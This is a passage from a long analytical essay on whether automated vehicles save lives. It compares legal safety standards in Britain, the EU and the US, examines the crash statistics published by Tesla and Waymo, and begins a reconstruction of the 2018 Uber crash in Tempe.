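Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. Automated cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them. The second aim is essentially to save lives on net, but a company cannot satisfy the Act by meeting that aim alone.

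The phrase resembles the British legal definition of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. It sets a much stricter benchmark than RAND's Improve10, because the average used in Improve10 includes drunk drivers. A car only 10 percent safer than that average would probably fail to meet the stricter benchmark.

The Act also requires a car to be able to drive itself safely and legally before ministers authorise it. A company is then responsible for how the car drives, and ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

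The details depend on the principles. The government gathered evidence on them in the summer of 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no company could obtain full authorisation in 2026. The government had announced a separate permit scheme for pilot taxi services from spring 2026, so some cars could carry passengers before companies knew exactly what "careful and competent" required.

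### European and United Nations rules

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of driverless car before the manufacturer can sell it. Under a 2022 regulation, the manufacturer has to show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to passengers and other road users, compared with similar transport services. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, less than a third of the American rate in 2025. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. The car must follow local traffic rules.

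The United Nations vehicle forum, known as WP.29, writes technical rules that many countries adopt. Its 2020 regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems prohibits the system from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, however good its average safety record. On 24 June 2026 the forum approved a broader global regulation for automated driving, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain, according to Covington. The regulation would have no legal force in the United States until NHTSA wrote its own rule.

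### One car under each standard

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, one of them a wheelchair user. An automated fleet replaces all the drivers and kills 50 a year. Four of the 50 are wheelchair users, because the software often fails to yield to them at crossings.

| Standard | Would it allow the car? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Net lives saved | Yes | 50 deaths are fewer than 100 |
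| US defect law | On sale, yes, but the company must fix the fault once it is known | The fault creates an unreasonable risk |
| German law and the 2017 rules | No | The car breaks traffic law and makes one group less safe |
| British Act | Probably not | A careful driver yields, but ministers have yet to settle the details |
| EU regulation | Probably not | The car endangers other road users and breaks traffic rules |

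The car is acceptable without conditions only if the test is a simple count of lives saved and lost. German traffic law is especially clear in requiring drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so that they do not endanger children, older people or people who need help.

The outcome under British law is less certain. If ministers measured "careful and competent" by a fleet's total deaths, the car might pass, since 50 deaths could be fewer than careful drivers would cause. Its repeated failure to yield would then count against it mainly under the requirement to drive legally. If the principles instead set a level of safety for each group of road users, the car would fail both the safety requirement and the legal one.

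Rules that would bar the car protect wheelchair users only if someone finds the fault. A European authority might approve the car if no wheelchair users were on the test track. In the United States, the fault might emerge only after the car had hit several people, although the company would report each collision to NHTSA within five days of learning of it. The American system gets safer cars onto the road sooner, but faults that testing missed are discovered only after people are harmed.

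### When a company has weighed the deaths

Victims can also sue, and American courts decide many claims about a product's design by a risk-utility test. The 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product unreasonably unsafe. Some states, including California, also let jurors in certain cases consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

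The test compares a product with a better version of itself. Suppose the wheelchair fault would cost $20 million to repair, and the repair would prevent three deaths a year. The US Department of Transportation values a life at roughly $13 million, so the repair would be worth about $39 million in the first year. That is more than it costs, so the design is defective. The company cannot justify the fault by pointing to the 50 lives the fleet saves, because the repaired fleet would save them too.

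Total deaths do matter if fixing a defect would create new dangers. Under the Restatement, an alternative design is not sufficient if it would prevent the plaintiff's injury but add equal or greater hazards elsewhere. For example, a developer could defend its software by showing that braking for every object it was unsure about would prevent three deaths at crossings but cause five in rear-end collisions. This is a narrower use of averages than the acceptable-risk argument because it compares two versions of the software, rather than comparing a robotaxi to a human driver.

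Punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, generally require something worse than a defective design, such as conscious disregard for people's safety. Knowing that some customers will die is not enough, or every carmaker would be liable. A company is in danger when there is evidence that it knew of a particular fault, put a dollar value on the deaths and did not fix it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, which the trial judge had reduced from the jury's award of $125 million. The court condemned Ford's managers for balancing lives against profits.

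In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Nearly all of it was punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. The plaintiffs had a 1973 memo in which Edward Ivey, a General Motors engineer, multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 each and divided the result by 41 million cars, to get about $2.40 per car.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react when a company weighs the cost of safety against the value of lives in "Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?" (2000). He gave nearly 500 jury-eligible people accounts of a car company that had decided against a safety improvement. In some versions, the company had first compared the improvement's cost with the value of the lives at stake. Jurors tended to punish the company more when it had done this analysis. Placing a higher value on each life should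 lead a company to spend more on safety, but it could increase the award further, perhaps because jurors used the figure as a starting point. Viscusi thinks companies should do these analyses, and he feared that they would learn to stop.

His participants read short scenarios and did not deliberate as real juries do. The companies in the scenarios were also saving money, whereas a developer of driverless cars can say that it accepted some deaths to prevent more. Jurors might be more forgiving of that, but a plaintiff's lawyer would point out that the developer also earns money by releasing its cars early. European manufacturers already have to set acceptance criteria for the risk that remains, so it could become common for a family's lawyer to show a jury the death rate that the company had decided in advance to accept.

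Britain and Germany reduce the need for such trials by letting crash victims claim compensation without proving fault. A 2018 British law makes the insurer pay when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and German law generally makes the keeper of a car liable even if no one was careless. Both rules partly address Endörfer's complaint on behalf of Jeb, since an injured pedestrian can be compensated even if the fleet made everyone safer on average.

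### Koopman's objection to averages

Koopman has made the fullest case that a favourable average is not enough. The risk transfer and the school-bus example in his work with William Widen, a law professor, concern who is harmed. Koopman and Widen also object to using an average to excuse bad driving. A woman who runs a red light and kills someone is liable even if she has driven safely for 30 years. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that the law hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible for the computer driver's negligence. A court would then judge what the car did in a particular crash, without first deciding whether the fleet is safer than human drivers.

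Koopman's standard does not require perfection. If a child runs out from behind a van and no careful driver could have stopped, the car is not considered negligent either. The standard can also be applied before a fleet has driven enough miles for anyone to know its death rate, for example when one of its cars drives past a stopped school bus.

The industry and its supporters reply that a stricter rule leads to more deaths. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee, called the cars "a tool to save lives by reducing human error", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames lawyers who profit from crashes for holding back safer cars.

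The industry's reply is a good argument against grounding a fleet for every fault, but a poor one against requiring a prompt repair. In the wheelchair example, taking the whole fleet off the road for a month would lead to about four extra deaths because human drivers would replace it. The fault causes three extra deaths a year, so the repaired fleet would need about 17 months to make up for the pause. But if engineers can send out the repair while the cars keep driving, perhaps more slowly near crossings, requiring it would lead to almost no extra deaths and would save three people a year.

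Koopman's rule is harder to defend when nobody can fix the fault soon. A court that compares each crash with a careful human driver holds the company liable for mistakes that only software makes, without counting the human mistakes the software avoids. Heavy damages could keep a fleet that would halve deaths off the road. Koopman can answer that the company should pay for the harm it causes, as other drivers do, and that a fleet that halves crashes should have lower costs than its human competitors. That answer works if damages are proportionate to the harm, but not if juries add billions in punitive damages.

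### Federal bills and rules in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute devoted to the safety of self-driving cars. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would also override state laws on automated vehicles. A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February, and its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists it at the committee stage.

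The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), Bilirakis's version of the bill, would move American law towards Koopman's position in one respect. It would require each manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The manufacturer would have to explain how the car detects and responds appropriately to vulnerable road users, defined to include people in wheelchairs. A car that halved deaths but failed to yield to them would not meet that requirement.

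However, the manufacturer would judge its own case and give it to NHTSA only on request. It could also leave out of the case how it checks software updates and monitors its cars in use. The bill would require quarterly mileage reports, which would let researchers calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the House subcommittee in January that some of the 16 bills before it were "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would weaken federal powers and remove state protections (Brooks (2026)).

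Other bills have advanced further in Congress. In May the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a five-year highway bill that includes the first federal framework for driverless trucks (Holland & Knight, 2026). The energy and commerce committee passed the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which would give NHTSA a year to decide each exemption request. Consumer Reports (2026) expected the act to become part of the highway bill. By late July neither house had taken the highway bill further, and Senate leaders were planning to extend the existing highway law only to 11 December (Ogozalek, 2026, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

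NHTSA has removed obstacles to self-driving cars faster than it has written tests for them. In June 2026 it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme from the last days of the Biden administration. Covington says companies had shown little interest in joining and safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme too weak. The agency has also proposed exempting cars without manual controls from rules on windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear displays. Carter (2026) reported in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that in October the agency proposed new equipment rules, including cyan lights, for cars that only a computer can drive.

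Tests of how well the cars drive are further away. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg in July that the agency wanted to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, with objective tests, and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He also said that robotaxis obstructing emergency crews was "not acceptable", without comparing this with the crashes the same cars avoid.

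## Whether developers can show that lives are saved

The driving tests that NHTSA plans would check how an automated car behaves in set situations. They would not measure how many people such cars kill per mile, which the acceptable-risk argument depends on. A developer can estimate that rate by counting deaths, which takes an enormous number of miles, or by counting lesser crashes and assuming that deaths follow the same pattern. Tesla and Waymo have both relied mainly on data about lesser crashes to claim that their cars make roads safer, and Waymo's evidence is much better than Tesla's.

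### How many miles it takes

Kalra and the statistician Susan Paddock calculated in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before its developer could say, with 95 percent confidence, that the fleet was no deadlier than human drivers.

To see where the number comes from, suppose a fleet kills people at exactly the human rate of R deaths per mile. Over N miles it will kill R × N people on average. If deaths occur independently of one another, the chance that it kills nobody over those miles is e^(−R × N). That chance falls to 5 percent when R × N reaches 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The required distance is therefore:

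N = 3 / R

Kalra and Paddock used a fatality rate R of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. At the 2025 American rate of 1.10, the result is 273 million miles.

A clean record of that length shows only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. To measure its death rate to within 20 percent, the developer would have to count about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. If the fleet were 10 percent safer than human drivers, just enough to meet RAND's Improve10 rule, the developer would need about 25 billion miles to have a 50 percent chance of showing that it was safer at all. That is roughly 90 times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

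In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman made a similar calculation when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. Assuming five to seven miles a ride, he found that the company would need roughly 20 years without a death to match the average human driver, and he called its statements that it was already saving lives "hype". That timetable is out of date, because Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, which would add up to 300 million miles in less than a year and a half. Koopman also objected that the calculation assumes no software update ever introduces a new defect, and that objection still holds.

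### Tesla's safety claims

When Tesla announced Joshua Brown's death in June 2016, it wrote that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot on, compared with one per 94 million miles for all American vehicles. One death is too few to establish a rate. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate could have been anywhere from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. If a second person had died the next day, the same calculation would have given one death per 65 million miles, worse than the American average Tesla cited.

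Stronger support seemed to come in January 2017, when NHTSA closed its investigation of Brown's crash and reported that Teslas had crashed almost 40 percent less often after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The agency counted crashes that set off an airbag and found 1.3 per million miles before installation and 0.8 after.

Quality Control Systems, a small statistics consultancy, sued to obtain the data and published its re-analysis in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. Dividing a car's miles into those before and after Autosteer requires the odometer reading on the day of installation, which Tesla's data appeared to give for fewer than half of the cars. For the rest, NHTSA left out miles that it could not assign to either period, most of which were driven before Autosteer was installed.

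Suppose 100 cars drive a combined million miles before Autosteer is installed and have one crash. Another 100 cars do the same, but nobody recorded their mileage. An analyst who counts both crashes but only the recorded miles gets two crashes per million miles, double the true rate. If the rate after installation is still one per million, Autosteer will seem to have halved the crash rate even though it had no effect.

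In the 5,714 cars with complete records, about 13 percent of the total, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after Autosteer was installed. Those cars may have been unusual, and the data did not record whether Autosteer was on when a car crashed, so the increase does not show that Autosteer is dangerous. But the re-analysis left Tesla with no regulator's finding to cite in its favour.

Meanwhile, Tesla had begun publishing its own crash rates. In the last quarter of 2022, it recorded one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.40 million miles for drivers who were not using it. Tesla compared these with a US average of one crash per 652,000 miles, which made Autopilot look 7.4 times safer. By the end of 2023, it was claiming a tenfold advantage.

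Much of this gap could arise because owners use Autopilot mostly on highways. For example, Teslas might crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and twice per million on other roads, whether Autopilot is on or off. If Autopilot users drove 90 percent of their miles on highways, they would have 0.65 crashes per million miles. If other Tesla drivers drove 30 percent of their miles there, they would have 1.55. Autopilot would then look 2.4 times safer even though it had no effect on crashes.

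The cars and their owners also account for part of the 7.4-fold advantage. The average American vehicle, which Koopman puts at about 12 years old, crashed 2.1 times as often per mile as Teslas driven without Autopilot. The remaining factor of 3.5 reflects Autopilot itself, the difference in roads and the owner's choice of when to use it.

Tesla's crash figures are also hard to compare with national totals. Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while national totals come from police reports and include many milder collisions. Figures published by Waymo suggest how much this can matter. Police reports record about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles nationwide, but on the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 1.06 crashes per million miles that set off an airbag in their own vehicle. A company that compared its airbag crashes with all police-reported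 ones could seem three times safer for this reason alone. Tesla's post did not explain how it arrived at 652,000 miles.

Tesla may also have put itself at a disadvantage by comparing its own crashed cars with a national count of crashes, which makes the average driver look safer than he is. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a country with one crash per 652,000 miles has one crashed vehicle per 362,000 miles.

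None of these corrections would show how well the software drives on its own, because a person is supervising it. If the owner brakes in time to prevent a collision, the trip counts as safe Autopilot miles. Tesla does count a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, so handing over at the last moment does not improve its record. But the crash rate still measures the person and the software together, so it cannot support a claim about unsupervised cars.

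In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It claimed that drivers using the system went about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver, and had five times fewer collisions off the highway. The off-highway figure partly addresses the problem of comparing different types of road. But these drivers still supervise the system, can switch it off when a junction looks difficult, and have newer cars than most Americans.

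Tesla has more than enough driving data to provide better evidence. In 2023 it wrote of "billions of miles of data", and human driving results in about 11 deaths per billion miles. Tesla could publish deaths by road type, software version and model year, alongside the same counts for Teslas that people drove themselves. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether its driver assistance has prevented more deaths than it has caused.

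### Waymo's published record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city and a list of its crashes that outsiders can match to the federal reports. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles and had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has since updated the figures through the end of June, when the total was 271.3 million miles in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

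| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95 percent fewer |

These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault, as the human benchmark does. They also cover crashes with people outside the car, which a fleet's overall rate can obscure. Waymo's cars were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93, and in 9 with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. The largest gain was at junctions, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of about 404. The smallest was in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. In most of the rear-end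 crashes that outsiders have examined, another vehicle ran into the Waymo.

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the number of human injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of them are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human benchmark would fall from about 1,024 injury crashes to about 700, and Waymo's reduction relative to that benchmark would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

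In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Waymo got this number by subtracting its 183 crashes from an estimated 1,024 for human drivers and assuming that each crash injured at least one person. Without the adjustment for crashes that human drivers don't report, the number would be about 510. Either number is a large benefit, but "at least" is wrong for an estimate that depends so much on an assumption about unreported crashes.

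The empty miles between customers also reduce the benefit per journey. If each Waymo mile replaces only half a mile of human driving, Waymo has 64 percent fewer injury crashes and 90 percent fewer serious ones than the driving it replaces.

Empty cars could also make Waymo's injury figures look better than they should, because they have nobody inside to hurt. The airbag figures are a useful check, since a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reductions in those figures are at least as large.

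Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. In October 2025 a Waymo that had stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge set off a collision between two other vehicles, and a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing hit the Waymo, so the rule excludes this crash. The same rule applies to human drivers, but they seldom stop in a traffic lane because they have reached the edge of their permitted area. The rule probably excludes few crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The Waymo avoided contact in only two of them, and another vehicle hit it from behind in 48.

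### The insurers' check

The weakness of all these figures is that Waymo employees chose the method. The IIHS comparison matters mainly because the insurers' researchers chose a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with the crash reports that companies filed under NHTSA's standing order, which at the time covered contact too slight for an ordinary driver to report to the police. It then narrowed down the reports in stages.

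| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports from all companies, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, or might have | 159 |
| Waymo's share of those | 89 |
| Waymo crashes with no human driver aboard | 64 |

Many of the duplicates came from General Motors and Cruise both reporting the same Cruise crash. The researchers then dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened with a person driving, or were not crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. They dropped two more because the accounts were too incomplete to judge.

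For the remaining 736, the three researchers read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors and the company name on its side. They accepted any answer that at least two of them gave and settled the other cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups.

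Waymo's 64 crashes over 50 million driverless miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same areas. That is a 68 percent reduction, though allowing for chance it could be from 60 to 75 percent. The 81 percent reduction in injury crashes is close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes would have been reported to police. If all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes counted, its rate would be 83 percent higher than the human one. Counting every minor contact would be unfair, but the researchers could have excluded too many crashes. Waymo's advantage would disappear if they were wrong about 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they excluded. Among all the crashes they judged too minor to report, 16 percent had some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's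 excluded crashes should have counted, its rate would still be 44 percent below the human rate. Leaving out the "maybe" cases would instead raise the reduction to 88 percent.

The results for individual cities are less certain. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes over about 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers, so its rate was found to be 4 percent higher. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been 48 percent lower. Waymo's newer figures cover 21 million miles in Austin and show 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

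Waymo drove 16 million miles in San Francisco, but IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes there. One likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars, which drove mostly within the city, with human drivers across an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's method gives extra weight to the busy streets its cars use. This is partly why the two human benchmarks for injury crashes are so far apart, at 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's figures. The adjustment for unreported crashes also accounts for part of the gap.

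Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers on either benchmark. Its own count across all cities is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 55 percent below even the insurers' human rate of 1.49, much the lower of the two benchmarks. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that many people would never report.

The insurers' sample is too small to show much about the risk to people outside the car. Waymo had one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent above the human rate, but the true rate could have been anywhere from a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's larger sample is more reassuring for cyclists.

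Neither research team could adjust for the speed limits of the roads the cars used. In the insurers' study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human crashes, so its cars may do more of their driving at the hours when people crash most.

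### Counting deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it says it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful result. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, 220 million miles would be too few to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers by the usual 5 percent standard. At about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a round figure slightly above the current American rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about 2.6 deaths over that distance, and the chance of none would be e^(−2.6), or about 7 percent. Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to 3.3 and the chance of none falls to 4 percent, which just meets the standard.

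But people have died in such crashes. Reyes Law's *Has Waymo caused a fatal crash* counts three through August 2026 and considers the cause of each unproven:

- In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and then another car hit him and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).
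- The third was the Dallas crash of August 2026, which happened after Waymo's published figures end and outside the five areas they cover.

The count for the 271 million miles should therefore include two deaths. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in about three crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, two around San Francisco and one around Phoenix, so the fatal crash in Tempe was probably the only one of these in the Phoenix area.

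Both deaths belong in the comparison, even though someone else hit the Waymo in each case, because the human rate also includes drivers whom someone else hit. With both deaths included, the national comparison is inconclusive. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing two or fewer deaths.

The national rate is also the wrong comparison. It covers rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's figures mostly do not, and it counts deaths per mile, whereas Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death over both cars' miles, but each driver has been in a fatal crash. A closer comparison comes from the insurers' data, in which human drivers on city streets in the study areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion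 miles, about 2.2 per 100 million miles.

At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo were no safer, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of being in two or fewer. The formula for a clean record also works for fleets that have had fatal crashes, but the number expected of human drivers over the same miles has to reach 4.7 after one fatal crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three, instead of 3.

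| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at the national rate of 1.10 | Miles needed at the local rate of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 573 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

By June 2026 Waymo was just short of the 286 million miles it needed on the local rate, and less than halfway to the number it needed on the national rate. It would have met the local requirement within about a month if it had no more fatal crashes in the five areas. That would still leave room for doubt, because the local rate includes fast urban roads where Waymo had driven few or no miles and where crashes are more likely to kill. If human drivers on the streets Waymo uses are in 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the company needs 420 million miles.

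Compared with human drivers, Waymo has saved an estimated net total of about one life to date using the national death rate, or four using the local rate, though a small net loss is still possible. Both estimates are far lower than a 95 percent reduction suggests, because even human drivers kill few people over 271 million miles.

Serious injuries are better evidence that Waymo saves lives. They are common enough to count, and most of the things that make a crash injure someone badly, such as high speed, also make it more likely to kill. Waymo adds that its cars do not speed, drive drunk or get distracted. It also reports that in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, and a rare software fault could kill people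 without first causing a run of lesser injuries. But Waymo's cars have serious crashes about a twentieth as often as human drivers, so they could be deadlier only if they had some such unusual fault.

Counting serious injuries also helps answer Koopman's objection about updates. Waymo combines all its software versions in one total, which would hide a recent decline in safety. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the same streets, so by the same formula, a new version would show that it was no worse than they are if it drove 14 million miles without one. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in less than four weeks. A test based on deaths would take most of a year at the local death rate, and by then the software would probably have changed again.

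### Which human driver to compare with

All of these comparisons use the average driver. Teoh and colleagues defend this choice but warn that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe". The average driver is the right benchmark for net lives saved, provided that the cars replace a typical mix of drivers, because it reflects how people actually drive. A stricter benchmark, based on what a person could reasonably have done, is closer to the British standard of a careful and competent driver and to a sober customer's own interest.

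Insurance data allow a comparison with people driving newer cars, many of which have automatic braking. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered about 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. They had 88 and 86 percent fewer property damage claims, respectively. The newer human-driven cars had roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer claims than human-driven vehicles overall, but Waymo's lead was so large that it was almost the same against either group. Those newer cars are now at least five years old, so a comparison with 2026 models might narrow the gap a little further.

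No one has made an equally good comparison with sober and attentive drivers. Police record which crashes involve alcohol, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober, so analysts can't calculate sober drivers' crash rate directly. To evaluate its software, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but the company says it lacks the data to turn that model into a crash rate.

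A rough bound is still possible. Kalra put alcohol's share of fatal crashes at 29 percent. Without those crashes, and with the same miles driven, the local rate would fall from 2.2 to about 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about four fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and the chance of two or fewer would rise from 6 to 20 percent. The evidence from deaths, already inconclusive, therefore becomes weak when Waymo is compared with sober drivers.

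To match Waymo's published record, a human driver would have to be in 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than average and about 19 times fewer serious ones. Being sober is not nearly enough to achieve that. Very careful drivers in the newest cars might come closer, but no one has published figures showing that they match Waymo's record, and they could not prevent most crashes in which someone else hits them.

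The choice of benchmark matters far more for Tesla. Its Autopilot figures showed a 7.4-fold advantage over the average American vehicle, but only a 3.5-fold advantage over Teslas that people were driving themselves. A comparison on the same roads might show little or no advantage. Because the advantage shrinks so much with each fairer comparison, it is a poor basis for telling owners that the system makes them safer.

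### Companies with no usable rate

Cruise published too little mileage data for outsiders to check whether its cars were better than the human drivers it criticised. The insurers' researchers found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would or might have reported, 38 of them in 2023. They judged that Cruise's car was, or might have been, the main contributor to 22 percent of these crashes, compared with 16 percent of Waymo's. The difference is a few crashes, and the percentages do not measure how often either company's cars crashed per mile.

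Tesla's robotaxis in Austin are harder to assess than its customers' cars. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to the middle of March 2026. Tesla redacts nearly everything important from its federal crash reports, including the account of what happened, and its fleet is much smaller than Waymo's. Human drivers would also often have no injury crashes over a small number of miles. The same review found five injury crashes for Zoox and two for May Mobility, which runs automated shuttles in several small American cities, and these counts have the same weakness.

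The largest gap in the evidence is in China. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, more than twice as many as in the insurers' study of Waymo. The Chinese government publishes no crash data for these cars, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says that censors remove people's posts about the cars' crashes and breakdowns.

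American regulators could close most of the gap in the evidence by requiring companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend monthly mileage reports by location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately, and one clear record for each crash. They had to read hundreds of crash accounts by hand for a study covering crashes through 2024, and they consider that method unsustainable as fleets grow.

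## Uber's test car and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had no record comparable to the more than 270 million driverless miles that Waymo can now cite in defense of its cars. Uber's car was unfinished and often needed help from the person at the wheel, so only the learning version of the acceptable-risk argument could defend it. That version does not excuse Uber if the company could have learned as much without the risk that killed Herzberg.

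### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data. That Sunday evening the car, a Volvo XC90 carrying Uber's driving system, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. At 9:58 p.m. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing her bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had working street lights.

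The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and the car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
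| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the car suppresses braking |
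| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
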